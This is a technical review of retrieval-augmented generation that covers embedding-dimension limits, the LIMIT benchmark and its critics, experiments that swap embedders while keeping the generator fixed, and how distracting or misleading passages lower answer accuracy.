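With two-dimensional embeddings and cosine similarity, no arrangement of four passages makes every pair retrievable as the top two results. Cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, so each passage and each question is a point on a circle. If the passages lie in the order A, B, C, D, a question's two nearest passages are always neighbours. Every neighbouring pair (A and B, B and C, C and D, D and A) can be retrieved by some question, but no question retrieves A and C or B and D. Moving the passages can change which pairs are unreachable,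 but there are always two. Three dimensions are enough for four passages. If the passages are at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, a question halfway between any two corners retrieves exactly those two.

To generalise this, Weller and colleagues write down which passages each question needs, with a plus for relevant and a minus for irrelevant:

| Question needs | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
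| A and B | + | + | − | − |
| A and C | + | − | + | − |
| A and D | + | − | − | + |
| B and C | − | + | + | − |
| B and D | − | + | − | + |
| C and D | − | − | + | + |

An embedding model fills such a table with scores. If its embeddings have d entries, every score is a sum of d products, so the table has rank at most d, meaning that every row can be built by scaling and adding at most d of the rows. The *sign rank* of a table of pluses and minuses is the smallest rank of any table of numbers with the same signs. For the table above it is 3. The paper proves that the number of entries needed to score relevant passages above irrelevant ones is either the sign rank or one less. (For the table above, two entries are enough if one passage's arrow may be shorter than the others and its length affects the score.) Because sign rank has no upper limit, for any number of entries there are tasks that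 embeddings of that size cannot represent.

How soon a real system would meet such a task depends on k, the largest number of relevant passages any question has. Mathematicians showed in 1985 that the sign rank is at most 2k + 1, however many documents there are. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *R^{2k} is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, derive similar limits for cosine similarity, where the minimum vector length is between k − 1 and 2k + 1 entries. Weller and colleagues accept this in an appendix to the later version of their paper, but add that the construction needs infinite precision in general.

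That objection is a serious one. For 50,000 documents and k = 2, a formula in Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, guarantees that five entries will separate relevant from irrelevant scores, but only by a margin of about 7 × 10⁻²¹. Ordinary computer arithmetic would lose it. The later version of Weller and colleagues' paper therefore asks how many entries, d, are needed to keep every relevant score at least m above the threshold and every irrelevant score at least m below it. If there are n documents and every set of k must be retrievable, the bound is:

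d ≥ log(number of possible sets of k documents) / log(1 + 1/m)

With 50,000 documents there are about 1.25 billion pairs, and a margin of 0.1 requires embeddings with at least 9 entries. This is only a minimum, but Bangachev and colleagues prove that the best possible margin, about 1/(2√k), is achievable with a number of entries proportional to k log(n/k), where n is the number of documents in the collection and k is the number each question needs. Doubling n adds very little to the number of entries, while doubling k nearly doubles it. Current embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, which is probably enough for questions that need a handful of documents.

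When a question needs only one passage, the geometry of the embedding space allows that passage to rank first. A question embedded at the same point as the current handbook passage would have a similarity of 1 with that passage and a lower similarity with every other. The difficulty is training a model to place the question there.

### LIMIT and the replies to it

Weller and colleagues also built a dataset, LIMIT, to show the problem in plain English. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing things that an invented person likes, and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes quokkas?" Exactly two people fit each question. These pairs all come from the same 46 people and include nearly every possible pair of them. A small version of the dataset contains only the documents for those 46 people.

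The comparison includes BM25 keyword search and a multi-vector model, which keeps a separate embedding for every token. The model scores a document by adding up each question token's highest similarity with any document token.

| System | Full LIMIT, recall@2 | Full LIMIT, recall@100 | 46 documents, recall@2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embedding | 0.8% | 4.8% | 19.0% |
| Gemini Embedding | 1.6% | 10.0% | 33.7% |
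| Promptriever | 3.0% | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (multi-vector) | 23.1% | 54.8% | 83.5% |
| BM25 | 85.7% | 93.6% | 97.8% |

Qwen3 had the best average of the six single-vector models on BEIR, a standard collection of search tests, but nearly the worst score here. Word matching does better largely because the questions repeat the documents' words. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the small version with synonyms, BM25's score fell by more than 89% and Qwen3's by 39%. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 questions correctly when given the 46 documents at once.

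These scores are poor evidence of "a fundamental representational ceiling", although *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), a survey, cites them as such. Weller and colleagues solved the 46-document version with 12-entry embeddings by adjusting the numbers directly to fit the answers, while real models whose embeddings have thousands of entries failed it.

S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, attribute the low scores to unfamiliar material, because few real documents are long lists of unrelated likes. They trained a single-vector model on part of such data and raised its recall@10 on the rest from about 1% to about 40%. Weller and colleagues had tried similar training, reached only 2.8%, and concluded that unfamiliarity was not the cause. One important difference is that Weller and colleagues trained on items that never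 appear in the test questions, whereas S and colleagues split one dataset at random. The higher figure may therefore partly reflect learning about particular people and items. S and colleagues' training also cut the single-vector model's recall@100 on ordinary web questions by more than 40%. A multi-vector model reached 98% on the LIMIT-like data and lost about 1% on the web questions.

S and colleagues also point to "drowning", in which more irrelevant documents score above the relevant ones by chance as a collection grows. Promptriever's fall from 54.3% to 3.0% between the two versions of LIMIT fits this account, since both versions have the same questions and right answers. On more natural text, adding a million web passages to a collection of scientific abstracts cut recall@10 by roughly 20% for single-vector embeddings. A company that keeps adding documents to its assistant can expect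 some loss of this kind even if it keeps the same embedding model.

*Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether geometry causes retrieval errors. The researchers kept the document embeddings fixed and used the right answers to search for the best possible embedding of each question. The embeddings they found gave a recall of 95% or more on almost all of the 20 datasets. Real models' embeddings of the same questions rarely gave a recall above 50%, and often gave one below 25%. Fine-tuning, or further training on the task itself, mostly improved recall on the training questions. On BRIGHT, a set of questions that take reasoning to match with documents, a fine-tuned Qwen3 model had a recall of 98% on training questions and 25% on new ones.

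Wikum and colleagues acknowledge that a better training recipe might close some of this gap. They also prove that closing it can be hard, using a task in which the right documents depend on whether the question contains an odd or even number of certain keywords. A small neural network could solve this task perfectly, but a learner with access only to averages over the training data needs exponentially many of those averages to do better than chance. The proof can't explain the scores on real data, because the task is contrived and a learner with access to individual examples solves it quickly.

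Dimension may still matter for questions that combine several conditions and have many right answers. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) construct a family of searches for which single embeddings must be exponentially large while multi-vector embeddings stay manageable. This is compatible with the 2k + 1 result if some of the searches have an enormous number of relevant documents. On their benchmark, ANDOR, fine-tuning substantially improved multi-vector models but barely improved single-vector ones. A search for every contract that meets two conditions but not a third might run into the dimension limit, though an employee's question about her leave is unlikely to.

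### From a missed passage to an unsupported answer

Whatever its cause, a missed passage harms grounding only if the generator responds to it badly. Let r be the retrieval accuracy. Let a be the share of answers containing an unsupported claim when the needed passage is found, and b the same share when it is missed. Every question falls into one case or the other, so the overall share of unsupported answers is:

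u = r × a + (1 − r) × b = a + (1 − r)(b − a)

Raising r by one percentage point lowers u by (b − a) percentage points. The embedding model determines r, but b − a depends mostly on how much worse the generator performs when the passage is missing. Even perfect retrieval lowers u only to a.

Suppose two generators both make unsupported claims in 5% of answers when they have the passage. When they don't have it, one usually abstains and the other answers anyway. An abstention counts as making no unsupported claim.

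| Generator | a | b | u when r = 0.70 | u when r = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually abstains on a miss | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.065 | 0.055 |
| Answers anyway | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.215 | 0.105 |

The same improvement in embeddings reduces unsupported answers by 11 percentage points for the second generator and by one point for the first. The first still benefits because it can answer some questions it would otherwise decline. But at r = 0.70, a developer with the second generator would reduce u more by getting it to abstain, which would lower u from 0.215 to 0.065, than by switching to the better embedder.

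The identity also works for incorrect answers, with different values of a and b. Suppose a generator faithfully repeats whatever it receives, and the retriever's misses all resemble the old handbook passage. "Ten days" is then fully supported, so b for unsupported answers might be 0.05, the same as a, and better embeddings would not improve grounding. For incorrect answers, b might be 0.95. Raising r from 0.70 to 0.90 would then cut wrong answers from 32% to 14%, but a team that tracked only a support score would not see the improvement.

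Questions that need several passages depend more heavily on retrieval. If the retriever finds each needed passage 80% of the time, independently of the others, it finds all three passages for a three-passage question only about 51% of the time (0.8³). To find all three 80% of the time, it would have to find each one about 93% of the time. For the generator that answers anyway, u would be 0.32 on three-passage questions, compared with 0.16 on single-passage ones. Better embeddings also help more when a question needs more passages. Raising the rate per passage from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers u by 12 points on three-passage questions and by 5.5 points on single-passage ones.

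The calculation assumes that misses are independent. Without that assumption, the chance of finding all three passages could be anywhere from 40%, if the misses never coincide, to 80%, if they always do. Passages from the same document are probably found or missed together. The calculation also counts finding two of the three passages as a complete miss, though a generator may well behave differently with two than with none.

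The identity is arithmetic and holds for any system. Using it to predict the effect of a new embedder is riskier, because that assumes a and b stay the same. Different embedders return different wrong passages, and some of these do more harm than others. In the Khmer study by Ros and colleagues, when BGE-M3 missed the right passage, its top three results still included a passage from the right file 58% of the time, compared with 40% for Jina v3 when it missed. Such a passage could give the generator part of the answer or lead it to a wrong one.

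Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a is 0.05 for both of two embedders. One finds the passage 80% of the time and has b = 0.30, so u = 0.10. The other finds it 85% of the time, but the passages it returns when it misses are more misleading, so b = 0.60 and u = 0.13. The embedder with the better retrieval accuracy therefore produces more unsupported answers. In practice, a can also differ between embedders, because the other passages in the prompt can differ even when both find the right one.

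A better embedder also changes the mix of questions. It fixes the easier retrieval misses first and leaves the harder ones, for which the generator may already have been more likely to invent an answer. If so, b rises even though no individual answer has become worse. Estimates of a and b from one embedder are therefore only a first guess for another, and a developer has to measure both again after switching embedders, using the same generator.

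## Experiments that swap the retriever and keep the generator

Running the same questions through the same generator and changing only the retriever is a direct test of how much the embedding model matters. Repeating the runs with a second generator shows whether the benefit of a better embedding model depends on the generator. Swapping the retriever can change every passage in the prompt, so the test measures the effect of the whole set and can't show which passage helped or did harm.

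### Three embedders and two generators on one law book

Butler and Butler split the Criminal Charge Book, a reference work from the Judicial College of Victoria in Australia, into 4,876 passages of at most 512 tokens. They wrote 100 questions about randomly chosen passages, trying to make each question answerable only from its own passage. They then tested each of three embedders with each of two leading generators of early 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Google's Gemini Embedding 001 and OpenAI's Text Embedding 3 Large are general-purpose embedders, while Kanon 2 Embedder specialises in legal text. They left all other settings at their defaults and used GPT-5.2 to grade all 600 answers.

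| Generator | Embedder | Correct | Grounded | Labelled passage retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kanon 2 | 95% | 95% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Text Embedding 3 Large | 77% | 96% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini Embedding 001 | 75% | 92% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | Kanon 2 | 93% | 97% | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | Text Embedding 3 Large | 76% | 87% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | Gemini Embedding 001 | 73% | 82% | 53% |

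Moving from a general-purpose embedder to Kanon 2 raised correctness by 17 to 20 points. Changing the generator moved it by only one or two. To test these differences, Butler and Butler fitted a model that compares each question with itself across the six systems:

score = question effect + embedder effect + generator effect + effect of the particular pairing + error

The choice of embedder had a significant effect on correctness (p < 0.001), meaning that if the embedder made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance less than 0.1% of the time. The choice of generator had no significant effect (p = 0.50). The interaction between the two was also not significant (p = 0.96), so there is no sign that the gain from a better embedder depends on the generator.

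Butler and Butler conclude that retrieval sets a ceiling on the performance of many legal systems. If so, retrieval accuracy doesn't measure that ceiling. With Text Embedding 3 Large, Gemini 3.1 Pro received the labelled passage for 52 of the 100 questions but answered 77 correctly, so it must have answered at least 25 correctly without that passage. Only four of its 100 answers were ungrounded, so at least 21 of those 25 rested on passages from other parts of the book, which evidently contained enough to answer the questions. The 34-point gap in retrieval accuracy between the embedders therefore overstates the difference in how often the generator received enough information to answer.

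### Grounding depends on the pairing

The choice of generator affected grounding only with the weaker embedders. Given the same passages, GPT-5.2 was less grounded than Gemini 3.1 Pro by 9 points when Text Embedding 3 Large retrieved them and by 10 points when Gemini Embedding 001 did. With Kanon 2, GPT-5.2 was 2 points more grounded, a difference well within chance.

According to the paper's summary, Kanon 2 improved groundedness by 4.5 points over OpenAI's embedder. That figure averages a 10-point gain for GPT-5.2 and a one-point loss for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it describes neither model. The two changes differ by 11 points (standard error 5.2, p = 0.033). In the same comparison against Google's embedder, the difference is 12 points (p = 0.017). These are two of six contrasts, and neither would remain significant after a strict correction for six tests. An interaction between embedder and generator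 is plausible and moderately well supported, but 100 questions are too few to establish whether it exists.

The previous section's identity, u = a + (1 − r)(b − a), links the ungrounded share u to retrieval accuracy r, with a and b as the shares when the retriever finds or misses the labelled passage. For GPT-5.2, Text Embedding 3 Large and Kanon 2 give two equations:

0.13 = a + 0.48(b − a)

0.03 = a + 0.14(b − a)

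Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.10 = 0.34(b − a), so b − a is about 0.29. That makes a about −0.01, but a share can't be negative, so a is best read as near 0 and b as near 0.28. On that reading, GPT-5.2 almost never added unsupported material when it had the labelled passage, but did so in more than a quarter of cases when it didn't. In many of the cases without the labelled passage, the prompt still contained another usable one, so the rate was probably higher on questions with no usable passage.

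The third embedder, Gemini Embedding 001, tests the fit. At its retrieval accuracy of 0.53, u should be about 0.13, but it is 0.18. A gap of five answers in 100 could be chance. But Gemini 3.1 Pro was also 4 points less grounded with this embedder than with OpenAI's, although the two embedders have nearly the same retrieval accuracy. Perhaps the wrong passages that Google's embedder returned were more misleading.

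For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the slope b − a is only about 0.03, since its ungrounded share was 4% and 8% with the general-purpose embedders and 5% with Kanon 2. A developer using GPT-5.2 with OpenAI's embedder could therefore have cut ungrounded answers from 13% to 3% by changing the embedder or to 4% by changing the generator, but only the new embedder would also have made many more answers correct.

Butler and Butler infer that generators may detect when a passage is relevant and fabricate less when it is. The scores alone can't establish this. The scores also have no category for abstentions, so Gemini 3.1 Pro may have stayed grounded partly by declining to answer. It can't have declined often, since it answered at least 75% of the questions correctly.

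Several features of the design limit how far the results generalise. The two authors founded Isaacus, the company that makes Kanon 2 and sponsored the benchmark. They disclose this and have released their data and code, so others can rerun the comparison. They also made the questions share as few words as possible with the passages that answer them. Lawyers often search with the law's own terms, and the gap between embedders might be smaller on such queries. The experiment had no keyword-search baseline to show how much this mattered.

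GPT-5.2 was one of the models tested and also graded the answers. Self-preference is unlikely to explain the interaction, because an internal review put GPT-5.2's grading accuracy at 99%, and leniency towards its own answers would have hidden its grounding problem. A more basic weakness is that two of the three embedders have almost identical retrieval accuracy, so the experiment effectively compares two levels of retrieval accuracy, with only one embedder at the higher level.

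### When better retrieval produces more wrong answers

The GPT-5.2 results suggest that better retrieval either improves grounding or leaves it unchanged. Smaller generators can behave differently. *Disentangling Faithfulness Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, by Mala, Gezici and Giannotti, tested three open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters with a weaker and a stronger retriever. The weaker was Contriever, an embedding model trained without labelled questions. The stronger combined SPLADE, a sparse retriever, with an embedding model and reranked the results. On HotpotQA, where each question needs two Wikipedia passages, nDCG over the first three results was 0.26 for the weaker retriever and 0.36 for the stronger.

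The prompt told the models to say so if the passages were insufficient. A judge model then sorted each of 1,200 answers per system into correct, "hallucinated" or abstained:

| Generator | Retriever | Correct | "Hallucinated" | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Weaker | 0.3% | 0.4% | 99.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Stronger | 9.1% | 30.8% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | Weaker | 37.8% | 9.3% | 52.9% |
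| Qwen3 4B | Stronger | 49.3% | 16.0% | 34.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Weaker | 37.9% | 13.4% | 48.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Stronger | 46.3% | 16.7% | 37.0% |

With the stronger retriever, every model abstained less and gave both more correct and more "hallucinated" answers. If a model abstains whenever retrieval returns nothing useful, its b is near zero. If better passages lead it to answer and it sometimes answers wrongly, a exceeds b, and raising r raises u. The two-passage questions may add to the effect, since retrieving only one of the passages could lead a model to answer without enough information to answer well.

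The labels don't separate wrong answers from unsupported ones. Every attempted answer was labeled either correct or "hallucinated", so there was no separate category for an answer that faithfully repeated a misleading passage. The table is better evidence about how often the models gave bad answers than about grounding in the strict sense.

Whether the stronger retriever is worth using depends on how much harm a bad answer does. For Qwen3 4B on HotpotQA, it raised the share of correct answers by 11.5 points and the share of bad answers by 6.7. If an abstention counts as zero, that is a net gain as long as a bad answer does less than about 1.7 times as much harm as a correct one does good. On DROP, a set of reasoning-heavy questions, the same swap cut Qwen's abstentions by 28.5 points but raised bad answers by 25. The result was better for Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA. About 74% of its attempted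 answers were correct with either retriever, so the stronger one mainly increased the number of questions the model attempted.

In Mala and colleagues' totals, the "hallucination" rate rose for all three generators on both HotpotQA and a second collection, HaluBench. For the models they tested, these totals don't support their conclusion that robust retrieval is essential for reducing hallucinations. There were exceptions within HaluBench. For example, Qwen's rate on the RAGTruth questions fell from 8.5% to 7.5%.

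### Blaming the retriever or the generator

Developers usually want to know which component to fix when an answer is bad. Butler and Butler assign each failure to one of three types, checked in this order:

- **Hallucination:** the passages don't support the answer, whether or not it is correct.
- **Retrieval error:** the answer is grounded but incorrect, and the labelled passage is missing.
- **Reasoning error:** the answer is grounded but incorrect, although the labelled passage is present.

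In the handbook example, the old passage ranks first and the current one second. If the system gives the generator only the first passage and it answers "ten days", the failure counts as a retrieval error. If the system gives it both passages and it still answers "ten days", the failure counts as a reasoning error, although the embedder and its ranking haven't changed. If the retriever returns only the booking passage and the generator supplies "five days" from memory, the failure counts as a hallucination, even though a better retriever would probably have prevented it.

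An error's type does not always show how to fix it. This scheme assigns hallucinations to the generator, but GPT-5.2's fell from 13% or 18% to 3% when only the embedder changed. With Kanon 2, generator errors made up a larger share of the remaining failures, which Butler and Butler attribute mainly to the sharp drop in retrieval errors.

Kim and Lee (2025), in *Where Does Legal AI Fail?*, reached a very different conclusion about legal questions. They took 1,039 questions that citizens had sent to the South Korean government, along with the official answers, and searched 41,389 passages of law. They tested every combination of three retrieval methods (embeddings, keywords and a mixture), two versions of a reranker and two generators, GPT-4o and the Korean model EXAONE-3.5. Each retriever fetched 200 passages, and the generator received the reranker's top 20.

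Swapping the retrieval method and reranker barely changed the results. GPT-4o's answers matched the official conclusion and reasoning in 12.5% to 13.8% of cases, compared with 10.4% without any passages. This is poor evidence that retrieval doesn't matter, because the three retrieval methods were almost equally weak. Each found between 29% and 32% of the provisions the officials had cited, and for more than half of the questions the 200 results included none of them. The grading was also strict. A judge model compared each pair of answers twice, in both orders, and cases where its verdicts disagreed, 43% to 46% of GPT-4o's answers, counted as inconclusive.

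Kim and Lee then used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of a correct answer varied with two retrieval scores across the questions:

log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁ × recall@200 + β₂ × nDCG@20

Recall@200 measures how many of the cited provisions the retriever found, and nDCG@20 measures how well the reranker ordered the top 20. In one GPT-4o set-up, raising nDCG@20 from 0 to 1 multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 5.16. A more realistic rise of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 1.18, which would raise a success rate of 13.8% to about 16%. In the same set-up, raising recall@200 from 0 to 1 multiplied the odds by 0.27.

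Kim and Lee attribute the negative effect of recall, which they call a paradox, to information overload. But the generator always received 20 passages, so passages ranked below the top 20 couldn't have overloaded it. Among questions with equally good top-20 rankings, a higher recall@200 mostly means that the retriever found more of the right provisions but the reranker left them out of the top 20. The statistical support is also thin, since recall had a significant effect on correctness in only two of the 12 set-ups. The benefit of good ranking is more consistent, at least for GPT-4o, where a higher nDCG@20 was associated with fewer incorrect answers in all six set-ups.

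The study also attributes about 72% of GPT-4o's incorrect answers to misinterpreting the law and about 27% to retrieval. A judge model assigned these causes from the question, the generated answer and the official answer, without seeing the retrieved passages. It marked "incorrect retrieval" when an answer relied on a wrong or non-existent law. But a generator can make that error even when the right provision is in its prompt, and it can misread a related law because the right one is missing. A developer therefore can't use these percentages to decide which component to replace.

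### Predicting answers from retrieval scores

Running a complete system on every candidate embedder is expensive, so developers would like to choose one from its retrieval score alone. Amaral Cejas, Guo and Tang (2025), in *From Retrieval to Response*, tested 12 embedders on SQuAD, a public set of questions written from Wikipedia passages, and on a private telecommunications dataset. Retrieval accuracy differed widely between embedders and followed the same trend on both datasets. It correlated strongly with answer quality on SQuAD, but less strongly on the telecom data.

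Parametric knowledge is an unlikely reason for the difference. A generator that has memorised Wikipedia text can answer some SQuAD questions when retrieval fails, which should weaken the link on SQuAD rather than on private documents. It seems more likely that the labelled passage matters less in technical material. Manuals repeat information, so another passage may contain the answer when the labelled one is missed, and some answers need several passages. A generator may also misread specialised text even with the right passage. Any of these would shrink the gap between a and b, and so reduce the benefit of finding the labelled passage.

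The difference could also be partly statistical. A correlation depends on how widely the embedders' scores are spread and how noisy the answer grades are, as well as on how much retrieval matters. It is also imprecise with so few embedders, since a measured correlation of 0.6 across 12 of them is compatible with a true value from about 0.04 to 0.87.

The best embedder can vary with the material, so it is safer to test on one's own documents. In *BES4RAG*, Canale, Scotta and colleagues (2025) tested six embedding set-ups on Italian news articles, transcripts of an Italian medical programme and English film material, and the ranking changed from one collection to the next. In *RAGalyst*, Gao, Pham and colleagues (2025) found no single best embedder across military operations, cybersecurity and bridge engineering.

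Canale and colleagues also found that on the news articles, Llama 3.1 8B with a good embedder beat the 70B version with a poor one when the prompt contained only a few passages. With more passages, the smaller model did worse. One of the two poor embedders was tuned for English, so part of the gap reflects a mismatch that a developer would normally avoid. The test used multiple-choice questions and didn't let the generator decline to answer, so it measures correctness but not grounding or abstention.

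The choice of retrieval score may also matter. For long reports, ten relevant passages that repeat one fact are less useful than three with different facts. *Beyond Relevance* (Samuel, Yates and colleagues, 2026) compared conventional relevance scores with scores for coverage, meaning how many of the facts needed for a full answer appear in the results. Its main coverage score, α-nDCG, works like ordinary nDCG but gives less credit to a fact each time it recurs further down the list. If an employee asked for all the rules on leave, a second copy of the five-day rule would add little, while the booking passage would add a new fact.

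They built 15 retrievers from five search methods, each used alone or with one of two rerankers, and connected them to four report-writing systems that all used the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The outcome was the share of needed facts that appeared in the report with a citation to a document containing them. One test set, NeuCLIR, has 19 detailed report requests and more than 10 million news articles in Chinese, Persian and Russian. These are the correlations on that set:

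| Report-writing system | Coverage score, by question | Relevance score, by question | Coverage score, by retriever | Relevance score, by retriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher, one query | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| GPT-Researcher, three queries | 0.35 | −0.01 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Bullet List, ten queries | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| LangGraph, repeated search | 0.33 | −0.02 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

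Samuel and colleagues conclude that coverage scores are the better guide. The advantage is clear in the question-level figures, but these pool all the questions, so they partly reflect that some topics are easier for both the retriever and the report writer to cover. The same problem affected one of the scores in Brabant's telecom test.

A developer choosing a retriever needs the columns that compare the 15 retrievers on their averages across questions. In those columns, relevance predicted the result about as well as α-nDCG for both versions of GPT-Researcher and fell well behind only for Bullet List. On the second test set, TREC's 2024 RAG questions, relevance did slightly better than α-nDCG with all three systems tested. Those questions are shorter, and one good document is often enough to answer them.

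Even with 15 retrievers, one outlier can change these correlations substantially. On the TREC questions, GPT-Researcher with three queries covered 51% to 62% of the needed facts using 14 of the retrievers, and 26% using the other. That one result lowers the correlation with α-nDCG from about 0.70 to 0.40, and it looks more like a failed run than an effect of retrieval.

Parametric knowledge can keep better retrieval from improving coverage. In a test with ten video retrievers and articles about major events of 2015 to 2023, better retrieval correlated with more accurate articles (0.65) but slightly less coverage (−0.58). Samuel and colleagues suggest that the model already knew about these events from training and used the videos mainly to check what it remembered. Coverage varied by only about four points across the ten retrievers, so the negative correlation reflects small differences.

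### Whether repeated search makes up for a weak retriever

The four report-writing systems search in different ways. GPT-Researcher can send the user's request as a single query or add two queries of its own. Bullet List writes ten queries and extracts facts from the results. LangGraph searches, looks for gaps in what it has found and searches again. In the NeuCLIR figures above, the correlation between a retriever's α-nDCG and the coverage of the reports falls from 0.81 for GPT-Researcher with one query to 0.29 for LangGraph.

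A weaker correlation doesn't by itself show that repeated search rescues a poor retriever, since it could also mean that the results were noisier. A better test is to look at what happened with the weakest of the 15 retrievers, BM25 keyword search without a reranker. The gap in this table is the difference between its coverage and the average for the other 14:

| Report-writing system | Coverage with BM25 alone | Average with the other 14 retrievers | Gap |
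|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher, one query | 44.9% | 56.5% | 11.6 points |
| GPT-Researcher, three queries | 52.7% | 56.4% | 3.7 points |
| Bullet List, ten queries | 57.0% | 60.1% | 3.1 points |
| LangGraph, repeated search | 49.0% | 54.5% | 5.5 points |

The two versions of GPT-Researcher give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the number of queries. Two extra queries raised coverage by 7.8 points with BM25 and made no difference on average with the other 14 retrievers. Differently worded queries give keyword search more chances to match a document's vocabulary, and embeddings and rerankers need those extra chances less. Bullet List with BM25 did about as well as single-query GPT-Researcher did on average with the other retrievers, although Bullet List's different way of extracting facts may have contributed. On the shorter TREC questions, the two extra queries added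 only 1.6 points with BM25.

But more searching did not reliably produce better reports. LangGraph, the most elaborate of the four, had the lowest average coverage, and with BM25 it did worse than GPT-Researcher with three queries. Samuel and colleagues argue that in such systems the bottleneck moves from the retriever to the language model, which must write queries the retriever can handle. They add that replacing a retriever is usually cheaper than training a language model to write such queries, so most developers would benefit more from a simple system with a better retriever.

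These figures don't measure whether repeated search makes answers better grounded. The coverage score rises when needed facts are properly cited, but it doesn't fall when the report makes unsupported claims elsewhere. Samuel and colleagues leave out faithfulness because, they say, it depends on the generation stage. But GPT-5.2's grounding on the law questions improved by 10 to 15 points when only the embedder changed, which suggests that retrieval affects faithfulness too.

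## Experiments with distracting, misleading and planted passages

Researchers measure the effect of a single passage by choosing the passages themselves and keeping the question, generator and instructions fixed. The baseline prompt usually includes only the gold passage, which contains the answer. They then add one or more wrong passages and measure how far accuracy falls.

The handbook example contains two sorts of wrong passage. The booking passage is distracting because it resembles the question about leave and mentions a period of time, but doesn't answer the question. The old passage is misleading because it gives an answer that is no longer true. If someone uploaded a false page saying that staff may carry over thirty days, so that the system would retrieve and repeat it, that would be a planted passage. Many experiments also use random passages, such as a page on office parking, for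 comparison.

### What one distracting passage costs

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, devised a score for how distracting a passage is. They gave a language model one question and one passage that didn't answer it, and told the model to answer from the passage or reply "NO-RESPONSE". The score is the probability that the model doesn't abstain:

DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

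Here q is the question and p is the passage. If a model shown the employee's question and the booking passage abstains with probability 0.15, the passage scores 0.85. The researchers excluded any passage that contained the reference answer or, according to an entailment model, implied it.

A high score can also mean that the model ignored the passage and answered from memory. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use the score mainly to rank passages for the same question, since a habit of answering from memory should affect all of them alike. They also checked whether it predicts harm when the right passage is present. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches with answers in Wikipedia, they paired the gold passage with either a weakly distracting passage (a score below 0.2) or a highly distracting one (above 0.8). The table shows the percentage of correct answers with the gold passage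 alone, and how many percentage points each kind of distracting passage took off, averaged over both orders of the two passages:

| Generator | Correct with the gold passage only | Points lost to a weakly distracting passage | Points lost to a highly distracting passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6% | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6% | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1% | 1.0 | 5.9 |
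| Falcon 3 3B | 78.5% | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 84.1% | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 80.9% | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.4% | 2.0 | 8.7 |

One highly distracting passage lowered scores by 5.9 to 11.5 points, even though the prompt always contained the answer. A retriever can therefore find the right passage and still cause an error by also returning a distracting one.

In one of the paper's examples, the question is which film has the song "On the Road Again". The gold passage names *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distracting passage says that many people believe, incorrectly, that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Given both, Falcon 3 3B answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. The distracting passage's distraction score was 1.00 for that model and 0.04 for Llama 3.3 70B. Across many passages, the more distracting ones were largely the same for every model, but some models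 were more easily distracted than others.

The example also suggests why similar passages do harm. A passage about the same song contains another film as a possible answer, while a passage about office parking contains no possible answer. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) supports this explanation. In its test, a model had to find one value among a growing number of similar decoys. Accuracy fell as decoys were added, and every wrong answer was one of the decoy values.

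Resemblance accounts for only part of the accuracy lost when a prompt contains many wrong passages. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026) compares prompts with the same number of passages and nearly the same length. The small model Phi-2 answered 52.5% of questions exactly right with the gold passage alone and 24.5% with 19 look-alikes added. Replacing 15 of the 19 with passages from far down the search ranking raised accuracy to only 30.5%. The four look-alikes still in the prompt may explain some of the remaining loss, but a model this small probably also struggles with long prompts.

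### Whether random passages help

*The Power of Noise* (2024) became well known for reporting that random passages can improve answers. These are its results for Llama 2 7B on Natural Questions, with the gold passage placed next to the question:

| Passages added | Accuracy with distracting passages | Accuracy with random passages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| 1 | 42.8% | 48.6% |
| 4 | 38.0% | 52.2% |
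| 10 | 37.2% | 55.8% |
| 14 | 41.2% | 58.6% |

The gain for Llama 2 was only about two points and appeared only after accuracy had first fallen. MPT rose from 21.5% to 29.3% with four random passages, while Falcon did not improve. The arrangement of the passages also affected accuracy, and Llama 2 scored only 33.9% when ten random passages stood between the gold passage and the question. In a more realistic test, adding random passages to four retrieved ones raised Llama 2's accuracy from 18.7% to about 25%.

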